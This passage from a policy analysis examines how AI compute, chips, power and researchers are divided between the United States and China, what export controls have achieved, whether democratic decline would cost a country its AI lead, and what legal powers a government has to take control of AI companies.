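Stanford HAI's report points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. American companies design most of these chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The supply chain therefore runs almost entirely through democracies, but it also depends heavily on Taiwan, which China claims. A war over Taiwan could change the distribution of AI capacity faster than any trend in growth, though China might suffer more from the disruption. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

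China's own chip industry is much smaller. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so they would total 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

China is clearly ahead in electricity. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan's market commentary, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. The commentary also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Heffernan thinks energy will decide the contest, but his own estimates suggest that China will be short of chips, not power, for the next few years. He estimates that the chips Huawei has made since 2025 can use no more than a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end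 of 2026. China's electricity advantage will matter more if it can get the chips, or if American companies start leaving theirs idle for lack of power.

The two countries are closer on researchers. Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race* reports that the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found the United States leads China in every area of AI except human resources. China also leads in AI publications, citations and patents, but these are loose measures of who can train a frontier model. That ability may depend less on publishing many competent papers than on having a few people who know how to keep a very large training run from failing.

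The gap in capital between the United States and China is wide. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that puts 2026 capital spending at about $764 billion for the five largest American cloud and internet companies and about $102 billion for China's major players. Private AI investment in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, but the Chinese figure excludes much of the state's investment through its funds. Chinese developers also have less revenue to reinvest. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

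| Input | Main holder | Regime type of main holder | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute | United States, 72% of supply since 2022 | Electoral democracy | About 10% |
| Chip design | United States | Electoral democracy | Huawei makes under 4% of Nvidia's compute |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | Liberal democracy | Chips with about half the density of transistors |
| Advanced memory | South Korea | Liberal democracy | Early production, about two generations behind |
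| New electricity | China | Closed autocracy | Over eight times US additions in 2025 |
| Researchers | United States and China | Electoral democracy and closed autocracy | Ahead on some measures |
| Capital spending | United States, about $764bn in 2026 | Electoral democracy | About $102bn |

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Given these inputs, one might expect Chinese models to be years behind. They seem to be months behind.

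The smallest estimate of the gap comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. Heffernan cites Stanford's figures for March 2026, when the best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, a gap of 2.7 percent. The percentage is close to meaningless because zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is a small margin, but many Arena questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the votes may be a poor measure of the gap on the hardest tasks.

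An analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is more useful here because it estimates America's lead over China in months. Heffernan reports a lead of about six and a half months. The institute used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and found that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

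If the lead depends on the ratio of American to Chinese compute, a sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, and each doubling adds about three months to the lead before accounting for distillation. By this crude calculation, selling China enough chips to halve the American compute advantage would shorten the lead by about three months.

The gap also differs by task. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British government assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, had significantly weaker cyber capabilities than the latest American models. Cyber capabilities matter more than an Arena score to anyone worried about states using AI as a weapon.

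Whether the gap stays at around six months depends partly on distillation, which requires access to the stronger model. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a future in which American companies learn to block distillation and protect their research, and the gap with China grows quickly. The gap could shrink if American companies kept releasing their best models to everyone. The comparisons behind the six-month estimate cover only models that outsiders can test, so they understate the lead of a company that keeps its best system private.

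### What have export controls done?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and also limits sales of the machines needed to make them. These controls aim to counter the share effect by keeping China's share of compute down.

China's chip-making has suffered most visibly. Without the latest machines, SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Heffernan cites an estimate that 26 percent of the chips from one of SMIC's advanced production lines work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. The tightest limit is on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes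 for it that year would raise this to about 11 percent.

Some of the better evidence that the controls hurt comes from China. Most of the experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, an article in the state-run Global Times, argue that American pressure will speed up the switch to Chinese chips. But one expert, Chen Jing, says that Chinese companies' existing Nvidia chips could sustain their current operations for only another six to 12 months, and that they will face greater difficulty when they need bigger clusters to train their next flagship models.

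Chips also get past the export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling the authorities catch. Epoch made one estimate from chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers and another from sales on China's grey market, and the two overlap. Trade records are consistent with smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

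Renting chips overseas was easier than smuggling them, and until recently it was generally legal. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using 36,000 advanced chips there through a cloud company. In mid-November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules that require overseas data centres serving customers in China and some other countries to identify who is using their chips. It is too early to know how well the rules will work.

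The US government has also let Chinese buyers purchase many chips legally. The Korea Times reports that the Commerce Department approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips to them, including Nvidia's H200, which does about as many calculations per second as an H100. If American companies had delivered all of these chips, China would have gained roughly as much compute as Huawei will make in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that supports the export controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November, after sending $2.4 billion worth of chips from that generation in one quarter.

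Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that export controls defeat their own purpose because sales to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, whereas a ban forces Chinese chipmakers to improve. He has a large financial interest in this argument, but it is a serious one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to be used for training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. Heffernan notes that China's largest memory maker has begun small-scale production of a recent type of high-bandwidth memory.

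The weak point in Huang's argument is that Beijing does not seem willing to depend on American chips even when it can buy them. When Washington lifted its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. Chinese regulators have reportedly told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic chips. China would probably be trying to replace Nvidia with or without the controls, and the controls make it harder. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, which suggests the controls are not backfiring badly.

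On balance, the controls have kept China's compute well below what it could have bought, though smuggling, renting and licences have undone a good part of the effect. The controls have held back Chinese models much less. Their longer-term effect is less certain, because Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which could make up for some of its weakness in printing small circuits, and China may eventually build its own advanced lithography machines.

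### American chips in the Gulf

Counting compute by country attributes each data centre to the state it stands in. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, both closed autocracies, are attracting data centres that use American chips, some of them built for American companies. It isn't obvious whether these data centres should count towards the autocracies' share of compute.

It is unclear how much compute the UAE and Saudi Arabia have. Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes data graphics, credits the UAE with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, second only to the United States, and Saudi Arabia with over 7 million. These figures cannot represent working chips. The UAE's figure alone is larger than Stanford's total for the whole world. Voronoi also gives the UAE only about 188,000 chips, so each would have to match more than 120 H100s, while the average Nvidia chip sold this year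 matches about four. The ranking probably counts sites that are only planned, and many plans of this size fail or shrink.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a data centre's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can reach many of these systems remotely. The distribution of compute by owner also differs from its distribution by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including compute they kept in other countries.

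Neither measure is quite the same as control. Suppose an American company owns and runs a data centre near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government could cut off the electricity, demand access for its own agencies or seize the building. The company could lock out users and withhold its models and software updates. The American government could refuse to license the next shipment of chips. It can also restrict access to the models themselves. Winter-Levy writes that in June 2026 it directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to the company's two most capable models, though it later lifted the restriction.

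If the Emirati government seized the site, it would gain a stock of ageing chips with no replacements on the way. Nvidia claims its newest design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous one, so a seized data centre would soon be well behind the frontier. The theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be worse, because the thief could copy them and run them elsewhere. It therefore seems reasonable to count an American-owned site in the Gulf as mostly under American control as long as it needs American chips and models, and as shared if a Gulf company owns the chips.

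Gulf governments may gain more influence by investing in AI companies than by hosting data centres. In its discussion of the war in Iran, Epoch AI warns that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, which implies that the industry now relies on that investment to some extent. A company that needs money from a Gulf fund for its next data centre has a reason to listen to that fund, even if all its chips are in Texas.

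Malaysia presents the opposite problem. The chips in Johor are often American, but many of their users are Chinese companies. Counting by location leaves the compute these companies use out of China's total, although they decide what to train on it, at least until the new American rules take effect.

### GDP and AI capacity

GDP is a poor guide to a country's position in AI. The United States has about 26 percent of world GDP and 72 percent of recent AI compute. China has about 17 percent of GDP and 10 percent of compute. The European Union's economy is about the size of China's, yet NDTV puts its share of compute at under 5 percent. Taiwan produces less than 1 percent of world GDP but makes almost every leading AI chip.

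The size of a country's economy matters up to a point. A small economy could not easily pay for several of the largest data centres, and the two countries with the most frontier developers also have the two largest economies. Beyond that, the capacity to build frontier AI depends on where the big cloud companies are, who can make the chips, and whom the United States allows to buy them. A fall in GDP-weighted democracy is therefore weak evidence that AI is moving towards autocracies. The share of AI compute going to the United States has risen since 2024, while GDP-weighted democracy has fallen.

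### Which change would move more capacity?

V-Dem's downgrade of the United States has already moved more AI capacity between regime types than China's growth has. The United States had most of the world's AI compute in both 2024 and 2025, but V-Dem classed it as a liberal democracy for 2024 and an electoral democracy for 2025. The remaining liberal democracies have at most the 18 percent that went to neither the United States nor China, and some of that is in the Gulf and South-East Asia. The change is less dramatic than it sounds, because the United States is so close to the boundary between the two classes.

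Using scores instead of classes avoids the problem. Compute-weighted democracy can be calculated by replacing each country's share of output in the formula for *D* with its share of AI compute. The drop of 0.18 in America's score, multiplied by its 72 percent share of compute, lowers the result by about 0.13. For growth in Chinese compute to have the same effect, China would have to take about 21 percentage points of the world's compute from the United States, which would triple China's present share. The score effect accounts for all of the recent decline, while the share effect has been slightly positive because compute has been moving to America.

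No American AI capacity has moved from democratic to autocratic control. If the United States became an electoral autocracy, roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute would move at once, including American-owned sites abroad that depend on American chips and licences. China's entire share is about a seventh as large.

The American change is also uncertain, so it is fairer to weight it by its probability. If the United States has a 3 percent chance each year of becoming an autocracy, the expected shift is a little over two percentage points of world compute a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will grow from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031, which is less than one point a year. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, the bottom of the plausible range, the American and Chinese shifts are about equal. This comparison leaves out the possibility that American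 democracy would later recover, which would return the capacity to democratic control.

It also measures shares of compute, while the argument for haste depends on who gets decisive systems first. China is about six months behind the United States, and a better training method or a stolen model could let it take the lead even with a small share of the world's compute, though its shortage of chips makes that harder.

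## Does a country that becomes less democratic lose its technological lead?

It probably doesn't lose the lead quickly. Autocracy tends to make an economy somewhat poorer, and persecution can do lasting damage to a country's science, but most of these losses take a decade or more to build up. If the United States became an autocracy in the next few years, its new rulers would probably inherit most of its lead in AI. They might extend it for a while by using public money and emergency powers to support AI companies.

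### Economic growth

From 1960 to 2010, average income per person was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 in other countries. Rich and poor countries differ in many other ways, so the gap cannot all be due to regime type. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) tracks 175 countries over those 50 years to estimate how much of it is. The countries moved to democracy 122 times and away from it 71 times.

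The main difficulty is that dictatorships often collapse during recessions. A new democracy therefore starts out poor for reasons that have nothing to do with democracy, and a simple before-and-after comparison understates its benefits. The paper deals with this by comparing countries whose economies had recently followed similar paths. Its main equation is

*y*(*t*) = *β* × *D*(*t*) + *γ*₁ × *y*(*t*−1) + … + *γ*₄ × *y*(*t*−4) + country and year effects,

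where *y* is the logarithm of GDP per person and *D* is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. The estimate of *β* means that democracy adds about 0.8 percent to GDP per person in its first year. The *γ* terms carry most of each year's gain into the next, and they add up to about 0.963. The long-run gain is therefore 0.787 ÷ (1 − 0.963), or about 21 percent, of which 17 points arrive within 25 years. Two other methods give 20 to 25 percent.

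Moves away from democracy seem to cause losses of about the same size, though that estimate is less precise. The effects appear slowly. Daron Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not noticeably richer after five or six years and only a little richer after 10 to 15.

The long-run gain falls from 20 percent to 6 percent if each country is assumed to have its own underlying growth trend. Even a 20 percent gain is small beside the original gap, as Marginal Revolution's sceptical blog post *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out. Adding 20 percent to $2,074 closes only about 7 percent of the distance to $8,149. The Atlantic Council's *Freedom and Prosperity Indexes 2025* (2025) estimates a smaller gain of 8.8 percent over 20 years, and also finds that the benefit takes time to appear.

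We can learn little about the United States from these figures so far, because *D* only changes when a country stops being a democracy, and the United States still is one. Acemoglu and his co-authors also found no evidence that democracy raises productivity, the part of growth most closely tied to technology. The gains seem to come from more investment, schooling and health care.

Research on populist leaders may be a closer match for a country that is declining but still democratic. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) define a populist as someone who claims to be the only true representative of "the people" against a corrupt elite. Using 770 books, chapters and articles, they identified 51 clear cases among almost 1,500 leaders since 1900. They compared each populist's country with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose combined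 economy had moved like that country's before the populist took office. After 15 years, GDP per person was 10 percent lower than in the synthetic control.

Many populists take office after an economic crisis, which may explain some of the later weakness, but the result holds when the comparison also controls for past crises. Left-wing populists account for most of the loss. Populism also differs from autocracy, and few populists become dictators. But courts, legislatures and the press usually lose independence under populists, which makes the study relevant to autocratization.

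Autocracy may harm economic growth more than official statistics show. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported GDP with the light that satellites record at night. The same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. At that rate, an autocracy that reported 7 percent growth would really be growing at 5.2 percent. Over 20 years, its economy would grow to 2.8 times its original size, while the reported figures would show 3.9 times.

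Light might relate to output differently in autocracies for reasons other than exaggeration, such as more heavy industry or patchier electrification. Martinez tested several such explanations in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), and none accounted for the gap, though something he didn't measure still could. He told the Harris School of Public Policy that the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, and that autocracies don't inflate figures that outsiders can check, such as trade. This is stronger evidence because differences in lighting are unlikely to produce that pattern.

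### From lost growth to a lost lead

A smaller economy can afford fewer data centres. The previous section's rule of thumb was that each doubling of America's compute advantage over China adds about three months to its lead, before accounting for distillation. If American compute shrinks by a fraction *x* while China's stays the same, the loss in months is

3 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *x*)).

| Fall in American compute | Doublings lost | Lead lost |
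|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | About a week |
| 10% | 0.15 | About two weeks |
| 20% | 0.32 | About a month |
| 50% | 1.00 | Three months |

If compute falls in proportion to GDP, even the largest estimates of lost growth imply losing only about one month of the current lead over China, which is roughly six and a half months. This assumption is crude, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for slower growth alone to give China the lead.

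Investment in AI could fall by much more than GDP. Data centres are expensive and easy to seize, so investors might not want to finance them in a country where courts no longer protected property. The country could then lose months of its lead instead of weeks. But this is far from certain, because a government that badly wanted AI could guarantee the investment itself.

### Patents and academic freedom

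Democracies produce more patents than autocracies, but they are also richer. In *Does Democracy Cause Innovation?*, Gao, Zang, Roth and Wang (2017) compared changes in 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. They found that democratization had no direct effect on the number of patents, their originality, or how often later patents cited them.

Academic freedom, meaning scholars' freedom to choose their research and publish it, seems to matter more. *Academic Freedom and Innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch, Franzoni and colleagues, 2024) covers 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. A one-standard-deviation increase in academic freedom went with 41 percent more patent applications and 29 percent more citations to them. The 41 percent figure is large enough to call for caution, because countries that free their universities often open their markets and join international patent systems around the same time,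 and the effects are hard to separate.

V-Dem researcher Knutsen found in *Why Democracies Outgrow Autocracies in the Long Run* (2015) that democracy speeds up technological change, which conflicts with the null results from Gao and Acemoglu. The evidence that elections promote innovation is therefore mixed. The evidence that academic freedom does so is somewhat stronger, and governments can restrict academic freedom without rigging elections, or do the reverse.

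Patents are also a weak measure of a lead in AI, because developers keep many of their most valuable training methods secret. Historical cases are better evidence of what happens to scientists doing the most advanced research.

### Germany after 1933

Germany was probably the world's leading scientific country when Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. About ten weeks later, a civil service law ordered the dismissal of Jewish and politically suspect officials, including university staff. Universities lost roughly 15 percent of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Göttingen, then one of the best places in the world to study mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody.

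In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger used this unevenness to measure the damage. He compared departments that lost many scientists with departments that lost few, and made the same comparison for buildings that Allied bombing later destroyed. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the decline lasted for decades. The same percentage loss of buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered.

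Losing the most eminent scientists did the most damage, because departments without them struggled to attract other good people. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) found that doctoral students in mathematics also had worse careers if their departments had lost their best professors. However, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that remaining scientists published about as much as before when others in their department were dismissed, unless they lost a co-author.

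Many of those who fled went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared patents by American inventors in the research fields of émigré chemists with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, mainly because new researchers moved into them. Some of those researchers would otherwise have invented something else, so the gain to American chemistry as a whole was probably smaller than 31 percent.

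Persecution therefore weakened Germany and strengthened a country it would soon be fighting. But Germany remained strong in science and engineering for years. In December 1938, almost six years after Hitler took power, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin. German engineers flew the first jet aircraft in 1939 and the first large ballistic missile in 1942. The United States then built the atomic bomb with the help of many European refugees. If the decisive technology could have been finished by 1938, the dismissals might have made little difference to who got it first.

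The comparison with AI is also limited because few politicians in 1933 thought that theoretical physics had any military value. The Nazis therefore gave up little that they wanted when they drove physicists out. Every major government now regards AI as strategically important, so an American autocrat would have strong reasons to keep AI researchers even while attacking universities in general. The researchers might still want to leave, since a government can exempt people from a purge without making the country attractive to live in.

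### The Soviet bomb and Sputnik

The Soviet Union shows how much a dictatorship can achieve in a few chosen fields. It tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States and several years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely. It put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961. Sergei Korolev, who led the rocket programme, had spent about six years as a prisoner, part of it in a labour camp.

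These programmes worked because the state could give them almost unlimited money, materials and talented people. It also partly protected them from its own ideology. While physicists were building the bomb, the state banned mainstream genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories, and Soviet biology took decades to recover. A regime can therefore damage science in general while protecting the fields it needs.

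The first Soviet atomic bomb is weaker evidence of Soviet inventiveness than it looks, because it closely followed an American design that spies had described in detail. The space programme was more original, but its lead did not last, and the Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four test flights between 1969 and 1972. Progress in computing depended on thousands of suppliers and customers as well as a few great engineers. Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's machines, and the country never caught up.

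Training a frontier AI model, like building rockets, takes a concentrated effort with huge resources, which a determined state can organise. But frontier AI, like computers, also relies on chips that improve quickly through commercial competition and on supply chains across several countries. The Soviet record suggests that an autocracy could hold a lead in AI for several years by making it the top priority. It gives much less reason to expect the lead to survive if the rest of the economy stagnated for a long time.

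The Soviet case also can't show what happens when a leading democracy becomes an autocracy, since the Soviet Union was never a democracy and began behind. A new American autocracy would inherit a lead and would only have to avoid losing it.

### Can repression pay for innovation?

Autocrats usually have reason to fear innovation because it can enrich their rivals, and inventors have reason to fear that autocrats will take what they build. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) argue that facial recognition in China is an exception. The technology helps the government keep order, so the government buys it, and those purchases help suppliers develop better products.

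They tested each step with data on local unrest, police purchasing and new software. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts. After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition systems and high-resolution cameras. Weather that normally encourages protest led to less protest where the police already had more of this technology.

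The paper then followed the firms that won these contracts. Two years after its first contract from police in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About half the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

Unrest might have occurred in places where technology companies were already booming, so the researchers repeated the analysis using unrest predicted from the weather. The results were similar. They also found no sign that firms without contracts suffered, at least within facial recognition.

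The economic mechanism is partly money and partly data. A company that supplies the police can gain access to large government collections of faces and video, then use what it learns to build products for shops or banks. Using the data doesn't deplete them, so the same collection can support both police and commercial products.

This mechanism seems much weaker for frontier models. A large collection of labelled faces is almost exactly what a facial-recognition company needs, but a general-purpose model needs good text and code, hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and a lot of compute. Police files would add little to most of these. Police contracts are also tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American cloud companies are spending.

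A chatbot can also embarrass a government in ways that a face-matching system can't. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the controls China has imposed as a result. Since 2022, major platforms have had to register algorithms that could influence public opinion and update the entry when the systems change. Rules for generative AI add identity checks, content requirements and human review of politically sensitive functions, and a major update can trigger a security review. Suppliers of police cameras don't face this regulatory burden.

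Censorship does not seem to severely hold back AI development, since Chinese developers are only months behind the leading developers with much less compute. It mainly affects what a model may tell the public. It does not have to prevent a company from training a model that writes excellent code, or a government from using an uncensored version internally.

*AI-tocracy* also measures a modest kind of innovation. It calls most of the new software "micro-inventions", and it couldn't establish whether growth in facial recognition drew people and money away from other kinds of AI. The paper suggests that the same loop may help explain Soviet aerospace and imperial Germany's chemical industry, but it didn't test either case.

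The broader idea may still apply to frontier AI. Rulers who believe a technology will keep them in power will spend heavily on it and protect the people who make it. In the United States, the state would probably contribute less by supplying data than by overriding local objections to power stations and data centres, guaranteeing loans, or giving companies large military contracts. Democracies can do these things too, as American support for the early internet shows, but an executive without effective courts or a legislature could do them faster, which is the most plausible way for autocratization to strengthen an American lead.

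### American science since 2025

The United States has already made itself less attractive to scientists, though the effects on AI are still small. In 2025 the administration cancelled more than a thousand grants from the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science. It then asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by 57 percent for 2026 while maintaining spending on AI. Congress, which often failed to restrain the president in 2025, cut the budget by only about 3 percent and so prevented most of the planned damage.

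Visa policy has been more restrictive. In September 2025 the president imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which companies and universities use to employ skilled foreigners. A company that pays its best AI researchers millions of dollars can afford the fee, while a university or a small start-up often can't. The Institute of International Education found that the number of new international students at American universities fell by 17 percent that autumn.

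Surveys suggest that many scientists are unhappy. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* asked its American readers whether they were considering leaving the country, and about three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 who replied said yes. But people who want to leave are more likely to answer such a survey, and many who consider leaving never do.

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 percent between 2017 and 2025, and by 80 percent in the final year alone. These figures imply that arrivals had already fallen by about 45 percent by 2024, when V-Dem still classed the country as a liberal democracy. Better opportunities elsewhere and earlier visa problems must explain part of the decline.

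Researchers already in a country may stay even when fewer new ones arrive. The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. This group matters particularly because its members could take their knowledge to China, the United States' closest rival, much as German émigrés took theirs to Germany's rivals. American-born researchers who left would be more likely to go to Canada or Europe, which would weaken the United States without helping China much.

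It is unclear how much of this results from democratic decline. Cancelling money that Congress had approved is a direct example of an executive escaping its constraints, but a government with strong courts and fair elections could also charge more for visas. The United States severely restricted immigration in the 1920s while remaining a democracy. An autocracy could also choose to recruit foreigners, as Singapore and the Gulf states eagerly do.

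### When the losses would arrive

How much these losses matter for control of AI depends on when decisive systems arrive. A student who stayed away from an American doctoral programme in 2025 would have finished around 2031 and might have become an important researcher a few years later. That student's absence will have made almost no difference if decisive systems arrive in 2032, but if they arrive in 2045, the country will have missed many years of such students.

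Suppose that the United States becomes an autocracy in early 2029, after a disputed election. Acemoglu and colleagues' equation, run in reverse, implies that GDP per person would be about 4 percent lower after three years than it would otherwise have been. By the rule of thumb above, that would shorten the lead by less than a week by 2032. By 2045 the economy would be about 13 percent smaller and the lead less than three weeks shorter. The decline of universities would probably matter more by then, as it did in Germany, but its effect is much harder to convert into months.

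Some losses could come faster. Perhaps a few hundred people know how to train the best models, and many of them could find work abroad within weeks. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle withhold chips, memory and chipmaking machines from an American government they no longer trusted. But neither loss is the most likely result, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection and the researchers would find little compute outside the United States and China.

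If decisive AI systems arrive within about five years of a change of regime, the new regime would probably inherit the country's technological lead, and state support might increase it. The chance of losing the lead grows over 10 or 20 years. People who expect advanced AI soon therefore can't rely on an American autocracy falling behind before it matters. Those who expect it in the 2040s have more reason to think that repression would weaken the country that built it.

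## If the government of a leading state turns authoritarian, who controls the AI built there?

The new rulers would most likely control it, even if private companies still owned every chip and model. The US government already has legal powers to direct, punish or take over an AI company. Courts and Congress limit those powers today, as does the companies' freedom to refuse, but a turn toward authoritarianism weakens all three limits. Very advanced AI might also free rulers from needing thousands of people to carry out their orders, which is an older limit on their power.

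### What the law allows

A state can gain control of AI without building any. The table lists eight ways the US government could do it.

| Method | US legal basis | Main check | Would the check survive autocratization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Ordinary procurement law | The company can refuse to sign | Partly, but refusing becomes riskier |
| Procurement ban | Two statutes on supply-chain risk | Courts can overturn it | Only while courts stay independent |
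| Emergency production orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Congress has to renew most of the act; companies can sue | Not if Congress and the courts defer to the president |
| Export licences | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Congress can change the law; courts have little say | It is already weak |
| Equity stakes | Subsidy laws and reviews of foreign takeovers | The company has to agree; Congress controls the money | Probably not, since companies agree under pressure |
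| Security classification | Presidential order; a statute for nuclear secrets | The order covers only information the government owns or controls | Partly, until Congress or the president widens the rules |
| Prosecution | Federal criminal law | Judges and juries | Only while courts stay independent |
| Nationalisation | An act of Congress, with compensation under the Fifth Amendment | Congress and the courts | On paper, for longer than in practice |

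The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, a requirement Donald Trump cancelled in 2025. It is unclear whether the act could force a company to retrain a model. Current regulations let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't normally supply, which might include a model without its usual restrictions, but the executive branch writes those regulations.

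Export licences give the executive more freedom, because Congress exempted licensing decisions from most of the court review that applies to other agencies' decisions. The executive can also use licences to bargain. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to sell those chips there.

A government that owns shares in a company doesn't necessarily control it. The United States took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by turning subsidies into shares, but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government gained more power from a single "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters.

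Officials can classify work that a company does for the government, but the current presidential order doesn't let them classify research that a company does for itself. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the law has treated information about their design as secret since 1946, no matter who produces it. Congress would probably have to pass a similar law to let officials classify AI research in general.

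Nationalisation is the hardest of the eight to do legally. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and he gave them back. President Woodrow Wilson had taken over the railways in 1917 under a law Congress had passed, and the government ran them for more than two years. A president with a cooperative Congress could therefore nationalise an AI company legally.

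An autocratic government may not need to nationalise an AI company to take control of it. Russian prosecutors arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man and head of the oil company Yukos, in October 2003. The state then sent Yukos enormous tax bills and auctioned its main production unit, which the state oil company Rosneft owned within days. A tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former shareholders $50 billion in 2014, but they did not get the oil fields back.

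### Which checks would fail first?

A company's ability to refuse the government would probably fail first. An American company can turn down a government contract when all it loses is the contract. Refusing would be much harder if the same officials also controlled its export licences, decided whether its data centres could connect to the grid, and could prosecute its executives with little resistance from judges.

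Congress would be the next check on the president to fail, if it hasn't already. V-Dem's experts think it has weakened far more than the courts have. The new majority may reverse that decline in 2027, but legislators can restrain a president only if he obeys the laws they pass.

Courts are the strongest check, but they can be slow. America's lead over China in AI is about six months, and a lawsuit can easily take longer. A company could win its case only after the government had used its models for the disputed purpose and moved on to better ones.

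A company could also try to leave. Its researchers could fly out within a day and its model weights would fit on a few hard drives, but its data centres would have to stay. The executive could make it illegal to send the weights abroad, and few other countries have enough chips to support a frontier developer. Pavel Durov, who founded the Russian social network VKontakte, left Russia in 2014 after refusing to give the security services data on Ukrainian protesters. He continued to run Telegram, the messaging service he had launched in 2013, from abroad. VKontakte and its users stayed in Russia, and the network's new owners were friendlier to the Kremlin.

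### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

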